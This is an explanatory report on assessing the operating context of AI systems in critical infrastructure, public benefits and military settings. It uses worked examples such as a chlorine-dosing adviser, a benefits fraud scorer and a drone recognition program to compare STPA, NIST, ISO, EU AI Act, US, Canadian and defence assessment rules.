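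A hacker who forged the same reading would cause the same unsafe recommendation. The second sensor could help in both cases, but a phone call from the contractor helps only with the bucket.

Good advice can also have no effect. The operator may set the right dose while the chlorine tank is empty, so the control room needs a measurement of the chlorine that reaches the water.

STPA is a worst-case method that keeps an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard already exists, so the list is thorough but long. With 20 control actions and four types of unsafe action, an analyst would have 80 combinations to consider, some with several entries. Each entry traces back to a loss, which helps to rank them, but STPA does not estimate how often anything will happen, so the company would still need something like the hospital's hazard ratings to decide what to fix first. The analysis also depends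 on the inventory, because nobody will examine a connection that is missing from the diagram.

### How failures spread

The water plant depends on electricity, and the grid may also depend on AI. Thapa and colleagues describe how a corrupted demand forecast could lead a grid operator to schedule the wrong amount of power, which could trip protective equipment and cause outages across several systems. The water plant's pumps would then stop even if its own adviser were working perfectly. Engineers have long studied such dependencies between services, but shared software and data add links that a map of pipes and cables does not show.

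Many operators may also use the same model. Suppose a town has two water plants that each make a serious dosing error on one day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both plants fail on the same day only once in a million days. But if a faulty update causes the errors and both plants install it on the same night, they could fail together as often as one day in 1,000. Installing updates at one plant a week before the other would restore some of the protection.

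Protective systems can make matters worse by reacting to each other. For example, an AI monitor might detect an odd reading and close a valve. Pressure then falls in the next district, where another monitor misclassifies the drop as a burst pipe and closes a second valve.

Speed matters too, because automated systems can pass on an error faster than people can investigate it. Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the whole time from the start of unsafe behaviour until staff have contained it. Suppose water at the plant takes 30 minutes to get from the chlorine pump to the outlet, where a sensor checks it. The operator then needs 5 minutes to confirm an alarm, 10 to test a sample by hand and 5 to close the outlet:

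30 + 5 + 10 + 5 = 50 minutes

Under-treated water starts leaving after 30 minutes and flows towards the town for 20 minutes. At 200 litres a second, that is 240,000 litres. A more accurate alarm would hardly change this volume, but moving a sensor to a point 5 minutes after the pump would cut the total delay to 25 minutes, so the outlet would close before any under-treated water left.

There is little evidence on how often AI failures spread between real systems. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources, of which 23 dealt with this spread and 157 with new capabilities for attack and defence. They attribute the gap to such failures being hard to observe, and warn that the counts do not show how common the incidents are.

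The possible cost is easier to estimate than the probability. Stix and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI systems that manage energy cause long blackouts. They calculate that if 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the EU and the US went unmet for three months, the loss would be roughly $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion. They do not estimate how likely this is.

With so little evidence on frequency, it makes sense to favour precautions that also help with ordinary failures. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which means limiting what an AI system may do, what it connects to and how far the consequences of a mistake can reach. CISA wants every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. For the water plant, this means keeping the printed dose table up to date and running an occasional shift without the adviser, because operators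 may otherwise lose the skills they need during an outage.

### Guidance for infrastructure operators

CISA and its partners tell operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because they can produce plausible but false information.

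The water company's adviser would probably be acceptable if it used a predictive model and the operator made the decision, but it would not be acceptable if a language model chose the dose. A language model that recommends a dose to an operator who almost always agrees is harder to judge, because the written procedure leaves the decision to the operator but daily practice suggests otherwise.

The guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment sets useful targets, such as 25 per cent less downtime, and requires false alarms to be rare. But the only risk it names is that staff may replace equipment too early. An analyst using STPA would also ask what happens if the system gives no warning of a failure, which could be much worse if the generator serves a hospital.

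The US standards institute NIST plans to issue more detailed guidance. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that NIST would develop a profile for critical infrastructure, a version of its general AI Risk Management Framework adapted to that sector. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. It will cover old equipment, widely scattered sites, testing, and systems that have to fail safely. NIST had no draft to offer at that stage, and the *Concept Note* web page invited operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and comment on the work.

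The note's examples are more ambitious than a dosing adviser and include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own and autonomous robots with backup safety systems. In guidance on agents published a few weeks later, the allied agencies advised starting with low-risk tasks, so operators will need to know which kinds of autonomy NIST considers safe enough.

Sheh and Stanley also say the sector needs deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models. NIST will have to decide whether switching off that randomness is enough, because a model can still give the same wrong answer every time.

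## What do civilian frameworks and laws ask for?

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (January 2023) is voluntary, and any organisation that designs, builds or uses AI can apply it. NIST plans to adapt it in a profile for critical infrastructure. The EU, the US federal government and Canada have binding rules that require certain deployers to study whom a system could affect before they use it.

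Suppose the invented benefits office, which wanted an assistant to summarise documents, is now considering a second product that scores current claims for signs of fraud and sends the highest-scoring ones to an investigator.

### NIST's Map function

NIST divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Once an organisation has its policies and responsibilities in place, it would normally start with mapping. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) splits the Map function into five categories:

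1. Establish the context.
2. Categorise the system, by recording what task it performs, what it cannot know, and how people will use and oversee its output.
3. Compare its capabilities, benefits and costs with a suitable benchmark. For the fraud scorer this could be the office's present method, such as random checks.
4. Map the risks and benefits of every component, including software and data from other companies.
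5. Describe the impacts on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society, with the likelihood and magnitude of each.

The first category has six parts. The office might fill them in like this:

| Part | What to record | Entry for the fraud scorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | Purpose, setting, laws, users, possible impacts and assumptions | The software assumes that a sudden change in income is suspicious |
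| 1.2 | Who took part in the mapping, and what they know | Two data analysts and a lawyer, but no investigator |
| 1.3 | The organisation's mission and its goals for AI | Pay the right people the right amount |
| 1.4 | The value of the use to the organisation | Find more fraud per investigator than random checks do |
| 1.5 | Risk tolerance | At most one wrong flag for each correct one |
| 1.6 | System requirements | An investigator can see the reasons for a flag |

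After mapping, the organisation should know enough to make what NIST calls an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. NIST sets no threshold, so the decision depends heavily on the tolerance the organisation sets under part 1.5. If the office waits until after a trial to choose its tolerance, it can accept three wrong flags for each correct one when a lower limit set beforehand would have ruled the system out. A decision to proceed isn't final, because NIST expects organisations to keep mapping as the context and the system change.

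NIST says the actions in its framework are neither a checklist nor an ordered set of steps. A small clinic can therefore use the parts it has staff for, but an outsider will find it hard to show that an organisation did the mapping badly.

NIST is revising its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), which remains available in the meantime. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the institute to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This could affect part 1.2 of the Map function, which asks for a team that reflects demographic diversity as well as broad experience. That request has a practical purpose, since somebody who has lived on shift wages would probably question the assumption about sudden changes in income.

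### ISO/IEC 42005

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to impact assessment, in May 2025. Part of it covers when to assess a system, who does the work, who approves the result, and which uses the organisation treats as sensitive or restricted. The rest covers what the assessor documents: the system, its data and model, its intended and unintended uses, the deployment environment, the people affected, the likely benefits and harms, how the system could fail or people could misuse it, and the measures taken in response.

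In ISO/IEC 42005, the description of the environment includes the places and languages in which people will use the system. Recording these would have been enough to raise questions about translation in the hospital's triage example. But the standard contains guidance rather than requirements, and the organisation again sets its own thresholds. A company can be certified against the related standard ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, but not against ISO/IEC 42005.

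### The EU's duties

The AI Act, which does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk system must identify its known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must then reduce these risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, can be judged acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and keep reviewing the risks after release.

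Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider also works from the "presumable context" of use. A company that sells the fraud scorer to 40 offices can presume that an investigator will look at each flag. It may not know that one office stops the claimant's payments as soon as a flag appears.

*Article 13* requires providers to give deployers instructions for using the system. The instructions must state the system's purpose and accuracy, the circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks, the measures for human oversight, and the maintenance it needs. This information comes close to an operational design domain. Providers have to include performance figures for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", so a benefits office should ask for them before it signs a contract.

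*Article 27* requires some deployers to do their own study, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) traces the assessment back to the UN's principles on business and human rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, so the water company with its chlorine adviser would not have to do one. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants would not have to either, even though recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses.

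Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates for the first two groups below, and the law's text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives the third:

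| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Listed uses such as benefits, recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their designs change significantly. A benefits office that installs the scorer in November 2027 could therefore have over two and a half years longer to comply than one that installs it a month later. The rights assessment also applies to the "first use" of a system, and the Act contains no explanation of how an office should assess a first use that took place years earlier.

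Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) advises companies not to treat the delay as a reason to wait, because the underlying obligations have not changed and take a long time to prepare for. The paperwork is somewhat lighter, since a deployer that has already done a data protection impact assessment can now refer to its relevant parts or copy them into the rights assessment.

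Deployers still lack a final template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission announced on 16 November 2026 that people could comment on its draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027, and invited deployers to try it on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final.

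Providers are waiting for technical standards. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has listed the first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. A provider that follows this standard can presume it meets that part of the law. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft standard on risk management, which would matter more here, had not yet reached public enquiry in February.

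### The fraud scorer under Article 27

The benefits office first has to establish whether the scorer is high-risk. The high-risk list in Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, but never a listed system that profiles people. This scorer profiles people, so it would not be exempt even if it only prepared work for an investigator. The Commission published draft guidelines on such questions in May 2026, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* notes.

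All figures in the rest of this example are illustrative. The office pays 40,000 households. A year's trial on live claims would flag 1,000 of them, and investigators would find fraud in 250 of those. Under the office's existing rules, a flag stops payments until an investigator has examined the claim, which takes four weeks on average.

Article 27 has six required elements. The middle column of this table shows what a project team might write without leaving its desk, and the right-hand column shows what it could learn by following a flagged household through the process:

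| Element | First draft | After mapping the people affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) The deployer's process | Scores help investigators choose cases | A flag also stops the household's income |
| (b) Period and frequency | Every night for three years | A household cleared on Monday can get a new flag on Tuesday |
| (c) People affected | Claimants | Also their partners and children, landlords waiting for rent, and people who give up claiming because they fear an investigation |
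| (d) Specific harms | Wrongful suspicion | Unpaid rent and missed meals, mostly among people with irregular pay |
| (e) Human oversight | An investigator reviews every flag | The review comes after the payment has stopped |
| (f) Measures if harm occurs | Appeal by letter | Payments continue during the review, claimants can complain by phone, and managers switch the scorer off if wrong flags exceed a set limit |

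The entry on irregular pay comes from a simple count. Suppose 10,000 households live on shift work or short contracts, and 1 per cent of households in every group commit fraud. That leaves 9,900 honest households with irregular pay and 29,700 other honest households. Of the 750 wrong flags, 500 fall on the first group:

irregular pay: 500 ÷ 9,900 ≈ 5.1 per cent wrongly flagged

everyone else: 250 ÷ 29,700 ≈ 0.8 per cent wrongly flagged

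An honest shift worker is therefore about six times as likely to lose a month's payment. An assessor who only checks a list of protected characteristics could miss this, because irregular pay isn't one of them. The disparity may still lead to unlawful discrimination if, for example, most shift workers in the town are migrants.

The office then has to rate the risks. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that would suit the task. It rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. The office might rate the danger to social assistance as high and the danger to data protection as low. Averaging the two would give a middle rating that hides the high risk to families without rent money.

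Continuing payments during the review would make the biggest difference. It would spare 750 honest households four weeks without income, or 3,000 household-weeks in total. The office would also keep paying 250 fraudulent households for those four weeks, or 1,000 household-weeks, and could try to reclaim that money afterwards. The vendor couldn't have made this change, because the rule is the office's. This is a good reason to require deployers to do their own assessment, even when the provider has done its part well.

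The 750 wrong flags would remain, and investigators would still question 500 honest households because of the way their employers pay them. Three wrong flags for each correct one would end the project under the tolerance in the office's NIST mapping. Article 27 contains no such limit. The office must describe the risks and its response, and send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, but it does not need the authority's approval.

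The people who stop claiming are the hardest to find because they leave no complaint in the records, but a local advice centre might know about them. According to *Recital 96*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the assessment, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The office may therefore ask the advice centre but does not have to.

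### American and Canadian rules for government

In the US, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Such AI is high-impact even if a human oversees it. This makes sense for a fraud scorer, because the investigator who reviews a flagged file might never have opened it without the flag.

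Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place. They must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects and its costs. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must examine it, and a named official must accept the remaining risk.

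If a high-impact system does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The second ground gives a busy agency considerable discretion. OMB's rules bind only federal agencies, so they would not have applied to the fraud software at Michigan's unemployment agency.

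Canada's federal government has required an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since 2019, under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A department answers an online questionnaire about the system, the decision, the data and the people affected, and each answer earns points. The total, as a share of the maximum, determines the impact level:

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Main consequence |
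| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system may decide by itself |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide by itself, after outside review |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must take the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | As level III, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

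Other questions cover mitigation, such as data quality checks and consultation. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from the impact score. A fraud scorer at 56 per cent would fall from level III to level II, and the directive would no longer require a person to make the final decision. The deduction rewards careful departments, but it can also remove a safeguard based on the department's own answers about itself.

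The Canadian levels do have one clear advantage over Article 27, because a worse result automatically brings stricter controls. The five approaches compare as follows:

| | Who does the work | Trigger | Are affected people consulted? | Is the result public? | If the result is bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST Map | Any willing organisation | Its own choice | Recommended | Its own choice | It applies its own risk tolerance |
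| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any willing organisation | Its own procedure | Recommended | Its own choice | It applies its own thresholds |
| EU Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | First use of a listed high-risk system | Optional | A summary, for public authorities | The deployer plans measures and notifies the authority |
| US M-25-21 | Federal agencies | AI is a principal basis for a significant decision | Where appropriate | Agencies publish an inventory of uses and summaries of waivers | The agency fixes the problem, stops or grants a waiver |
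| Canada | Federal departments | A system makes or supports an administrative decision | Earns mitigation points | Yes | Stricter controls at each level |

Article 27 also has weak penalties. The Act sets maximum fines for breaching a list of duties, including most of deployers' duties, but the rights assessment is not on the list. Each member state has to decide the penalty for a missing or careless assessment.

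### How good are completed assessments?

Nobody can yet judge assessments under Article 27, because the duty to do them hasn't begun. The closest evidence comes from interviews that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held with providers, deployers and AI experts in several countries, including Germany and Ireland. The interviews covered areas such as employment, policing and public benefits (Riehle, 2026, *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*). FRA's *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) concludes that many developers, sellers and users of high-risk AI lack the knowledge to judge methodically how a system could endanger people's fundamental rights, or to reduce the danger. It also reports little awareness of the different rights that a system can affect.

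Interviews can't show how common this problem is among organisations, and the organisations interviewed did not yet have a template or an imminent deadline. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that a legal duty will produce good assessments without training.

In December 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the first AI risk assessments that federal agencies had written for critical infrastructure sectors such as energy and water. It found that none fully evaluated the level of risk, because none combined the severity of a harm with its probability. The auditors blamed much of this on the guidance, which had not told agencies to combine the two. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to improve the guidance.

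The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems in 2024. They reported 433 systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half. Some of these systems were experiments or did minor office work, so an unassessed system was not necessarily dangerous. Still, the figure suggests that an audit limited to finished assessments would give too favourable a picture.

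Outside review can find faults in a finished assessment, as a British case shows. South Wales Police wrote a data protection impact assessment before it used live facial recognition in public places. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the document had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force had relied partly on the manufacturer, which kept the details of its training data confidential.

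### Who fills in the form?

Critics worry that impact assessments become forms that a system's own builders fill in. The EU lets providers assess their own compliance for most uses listed in Annex III. The deployer writes the rights assessment, but relies on the provider's information and, in similar cases, may rely on an assessment the provider has already done. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), criticises this duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

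The project manager in the benefits office has signed a contract, promised savings and hired investigators, and so has an incentive to keep the project going. If the same person rates the risks, they are unlikely to give a rating that ends it, even if they answer every question honestly.

Defenders can reply that builders must take part, because they know where the data is thin and which errors appeared in testing. FRA's interviews also suggest that ignorance is at least as common a problem as bad faith, and a good template can help with ignorance. Two years before the Commission published its draft, Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, set out what a model template should contain. Neither reply justifies giving the builder the final say. The American requirement for an independent reviewer and the Canadian one for outside review from level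 II both keep the builder's knowledge and let someone else object. The Canadian version is stronger, since a reviewer from the same agency may have the same superiors as the project manager.

Cyber Security 360's *DPIA, LIA e FRIA* explains that one system in the EU may need up to three assessments, covering data protection, the organisation's legitimate interest in using the data, and fundamental rights. Three departments may describe the same system at different times, and their descriptions may not match. The article recommends describing the system once, before anyone assesses it. The Digital Omnibus makes this easier by allowing cross-references. But if the shared description leaves out the stopped payments, all three assessments will leave them out too.

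The most direct answer to the criticism is to involve the people affected. ECNL, a legal non-profit, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which takes public authorities through an assessment in five phases. *Proposing PaFRIA* offers deployers a participatory process designed for the AI Act. Both are voluntary, and small organisations may not have time to participate. An advice centre with two employees, for example, cannot study every system that a city wants to buy.

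The benefits office could pay the centre for a day's work and publish the centre's objections next to its own replies. The centre's staff would not need to understand the model. They could start with what happened to the rent of the last ten clients whose payments stopped.

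## How do armed forces analyse the setting of an AI system?

The EU's AI Act excludes systems with an exclusively military purpose, so it doesn't require an army that buys a targeting aid to complete a rights assessment. But armies were studying the places where they would operate long before the Act. In a procedure called intelligence preparation of the operational environment, military staff describe the terrain, adversary and civilians before an operation. Lawyers and engineers use other methods to examine the weapon or software itself, often years earlier and without a particular location in mind.

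Suppose a brigade has to hold a river valley in winter against an enemy with truck-mounted rocket launchers. The brigade flies unarmed reconnaissance drones and wants to add a recognition program that marks possible launchers in their video for an analyst to check. The valley and its figures are invented.

### Four steps and two checklists

American doctrine divides the procedure into four steps.

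1. Define the environment. The intelligence staff mark the area in which the brigade will operate and a larger area from which something could affect it. Here the larger area takes in a rail yard 80 kilometres away, where the launchers arrive. The staff also list what they don't know, such as how much weight the river ice will bear.
2. Describe its effects. The staff work out how terrain, weather and civilians change what each side can do, and draw the results on map overlays. Frozen fields let heavy trucks leave the road, and low cloud forces the drones down on most mornings.
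3. Evaluate the adversary. From past behaviour and known equipment, the staff describe how this enemy prefers to fight. Its launchers work in threes, fire, and drive into a barn within five minutes.
4. Determine the adversary's courses of action. The staff fit those habits to the actual valley and write out several plans the enemy could follow, including the most likely and the most dangerous. For each plan they note what they would expect to see first, and where. The drones then watch those places.

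The fourth step produces predictions that the staff can check. If no trucks leave the rail yard by the expected night, the staff have reason to doubt the plan they thought most likely.

A map of hills and tanks can easily leave out the people who live there, so staffs also use two checklists. PMESII stands for political, military, economic, social, information and infrastructure. ASCOPE stands for areas, structures, capabilities, organisations, people and events. Crossing them gives a grid of 36 cells, and nine of the valley's might look like this:

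| | Structures | People | Events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | A sugar factory beside the river road | Lorry drivers who work at night | The beet harvest, from October to January |
| Social | A school that serves as a shelter | Families who fled from across the river | Funeral processions on the valley road |
| Infrastructure | A bridge that can carry 40 tonnes | Two engineers who can restart the power station | Power cuts every evening from six |

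A commander would probably read the harvest entry as a warning about traffic. It is also a warning about the recognition program, because a beet lorry under a tarpaulin is long, high and covered, and so is a launcher. Suppose the program marks 90 per cent of launchers and 3 per cent of lorries, and the valley holds four launchers. Outside the harvest there are 40 lorries on the road:

launchers marked: 4 × 0.9 = 3.6

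lorries marked: 40 × 0.03 = 1.2

Three in four of the program's marks are then correct. During the harvest there are 400 lorries, the program marks 12 of them, and only 23 per cent of its marks are correct, although the program hasn't changed. An analyst who learned to trust its marks in September would be wrong most of the time in November.

### What the procedure leaves out

Intelligence preparation prepares an operation, not an AI system. It helps a commander decide where to put people and sensors, and it does consider how weather affects equipment. But none of its steps asks which images the supplier used to train the program. At least four subjects need adding:

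| Addition | Question for the staff | Possible answer in the valley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor conditions | Will the camera produce images like the ones in the training data? | Under low cloud the drones see vehicles from the side, but the training images came from above |
| Data coverage | Which local objects, seasons and backgrounds are missing from the data? | Snow, barns and beet lorries |
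| Deception aimed at the model | What would fool the program without fooling a person? | Wooden frames under tarpaulins, or branches tied to a real launcher |
| Loss of communications | What do the drone and the program do when the link fails? | The screen keeps showing the last marks, which may be ten minutes old |

Poor sensor conditions and gaps in training data can greatly reduce an AI system's accuracy. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, cite Bloomberg's account of recognition software from the Pentagon's Maven project. The software correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent of the time in falling snow. Soldiers were correct 84 per cent of the time. In a 2021 Air Force test, another recognition system detected missile threats 25 per cent of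 the time because the footage came from a different angle than its training data.

Bloomberg published the Maven figures in 2024, and today's models may well do better, but their performance will probably still depend on conditions. Judging whether a system will work in snow takes both a weather officer, who can forecast the snow, and the developer, who alone knows whether the training images included any.

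Staff who evaluate an adversary already look for decoys, but they tend to think of ones that would fool people. The program may mark a crude wooden frame as a launcher even though an analyst would see at once that it is fake. If the enemy puts up 50 of these frames and the program marks them all, the analyst has 50 more marks to dismiss and less time for the real launchers. On lost communications, Toh and Ayoub report that jamming, including GPS blackouts, disrupted the AI-powered drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine.

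The brigade could learn much of this in an afternoon by flying the drones below the cloud over its own trucks and a few borrowed lorries, putting up a decoy or two, and cutting the link. This wouldn't replace the developer's tests, but it could cover vehicles those tests may have left out, such as beet lorries.

### Legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

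Because of the word "some", reviewers have to consider the setting. The law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. An autonomous drone might pass that test in an empty desert but fail it in a valley full of lorries. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use and do not try to foresee every misuse, so their conclusion depends heavily on what use the project team records as expected. An approval based on open terrain is of little help to a brigade operating in such a valley.

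States rarely publish these reviews, and the article does not require them to. Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers software that only recommends targets. Frequent updates also make it hard to decide when a changed model counts as a new weapon.

The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. In October 2026 the Pentagon said reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information, according to a press release reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials who refuse a request must give their reasons in writing and treat delay as an operational risk.

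Under the same policy, a system that has passed a weapons safety review doesn't need another if its configuration and intended use stay the same and no significant change has made it riskier. This is sensible for two similar desert bases, but would be less so if officials counted "defending a base" as one use case and the second base was beside an airport. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on 10 November that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a corrected copy of the guidance, so some details may have changed.

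### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) comes closer than the other military instruments to requiring an operational design domain. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

The directive does not cover the brigade's unarmed drones or software that only draws up a list for people to read. An armed version of the drone would be semi-autonomous if it could attack only the three launchers that an operator had picked out. It would be autonomous if it could attack any launcher it found in the valley, because a type of vehicle does not count as a "specific target group" under the directive.

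Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. Several of the directive's requirements concern the setting:

| Requirement | What it could mean for the armed drone |
| --- | --- |
| Works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts | A test team hides launchers among lorries and changes its tricks between flights |
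| Keeps to limits of time, area and other conditions, or else stops or asks the operator | The drone breaks off at the edge of the valley |
| Design and plan of use account for risks to non-targets | The plan covers lorry drivers and the families in the school |
| Somebody monitors changes in the environment, the data and the use | Somebody notices that the harvest has begun |
| A substantially different environment, target set or expected countermeasure requires a new review | An approval for the desert does not cover the valley |

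Under the second requirement, a drone whose link is jammed has to stop if it can't keep to its limits, because it can't get instructions from the operator.

The Department of Defense also defines failure broadly, including jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations as well as malfunctions and human error. A team that follows this definition has to study accidents and hostile acts together, as Khlaaf recommends for AI in general. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an "acceptable" level while still carrying out the mission. The directive gives no figure for that level, but it requires officials to prioritise research on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

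Toh and Ayoub object that the 2023 version asks for "sufficient confidence" that systems are robust enough, whereas the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" it. The newer wording is more accurate, because no test can ensure that a weapon will never fail. The bigger weakness is that the 2023 version gives no figure for sufficient confidence, so two reviewers could disagree about whether the same results are sufficient.

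Their criticism of the exemptions is stronger. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other incoming equipment are also exempt. In 2019 the department disclosed that no weapon had ever had to go through senior review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether this was still true. Since 2025 Congress has required reports on waivers, from which its defence committees can learn how often the department waives the review, but not how good the completed reviews are.

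### British, American and European guidance

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers AI throughout defence, so it would apply to the recognition program as well as to an armed drone. It makes project teams responsible for applying the ministry's five ethical principles. One of these, reliability, requires a system to perform within set limits, which teams must review when they deploy it in a new context. Moving the brigade's program from a desert to a snowy valley would require such a review.

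The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. Under the reliability principle, systems should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout their lives. The Pentagon's 2023 responsible AI toolkit turns the principles into questions for project teams, who describe the intended use, the people it could affect and the ways it could go wrong. A companion for generative AI followed in 2024. The department's 2025 assurance framework focuses on evidence that a system will work as intended in its mission. For a system used in a snowy valley, that would have to include evidence of how it performs in snow.

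The usefulness of questions like these depends on the answers. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, gave suppliers worksheets based on the same principles. In its own review a year later, the unit found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and basic details of how their algorithms worked, as Toh and Ayoub recount. The department lacked the staff and tools to check compliance, so it depended on suppliers to monitor themselves. The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025.

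KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a newer survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO questioned one official from each of 10 military AI projects, out of more than 300. Six had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, which is mildly encouraging because a team has to look for such risks to find them. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

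The European Defence Agency published a white paper on the trustworthiness of military AI in 2025. Following it is voluntary for national ministries and companies. It mainly helps them apply civilian engineering methods and standards to defence, which the AI Act does not cover. Those methods tie any claim about a system to a stated use and stated conditions, so a supplier who calls a program trustworthy should also be able to state the conditions in which it is trustworthy, such as the weather.

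### NSPM-11 and the update to the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June and gives the deadline as 3 September. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth what the Pentagon was doing to keep such a quick revision from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies.

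The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it publicly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in April it approved new targeting doctrine without public disclosure. That doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. Until a new directive comes out, the 2023 version is the latest that people outside the government can examine, and they cannot tell what an update says about operating conditions.

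The memorandum requires AI for national security to be both reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. If the brigade's supplier designed the program for clear weather, a reliability test would use clear days, and a robustness test would include snow.

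Testing a system beyond the limits is a good idea because an enemy will try to push it past them, but the memorandum sets no minimum for performance there. An update could require harder tests for robustness, or it could drop some limits on the grounds that a robust system is fit for any place. The provision to look for in an update is the requirement for a new review when the intended environment changes substantially. Without it, an approval would be much weaker evidence that the weapon is suitable for the place where troops use it.

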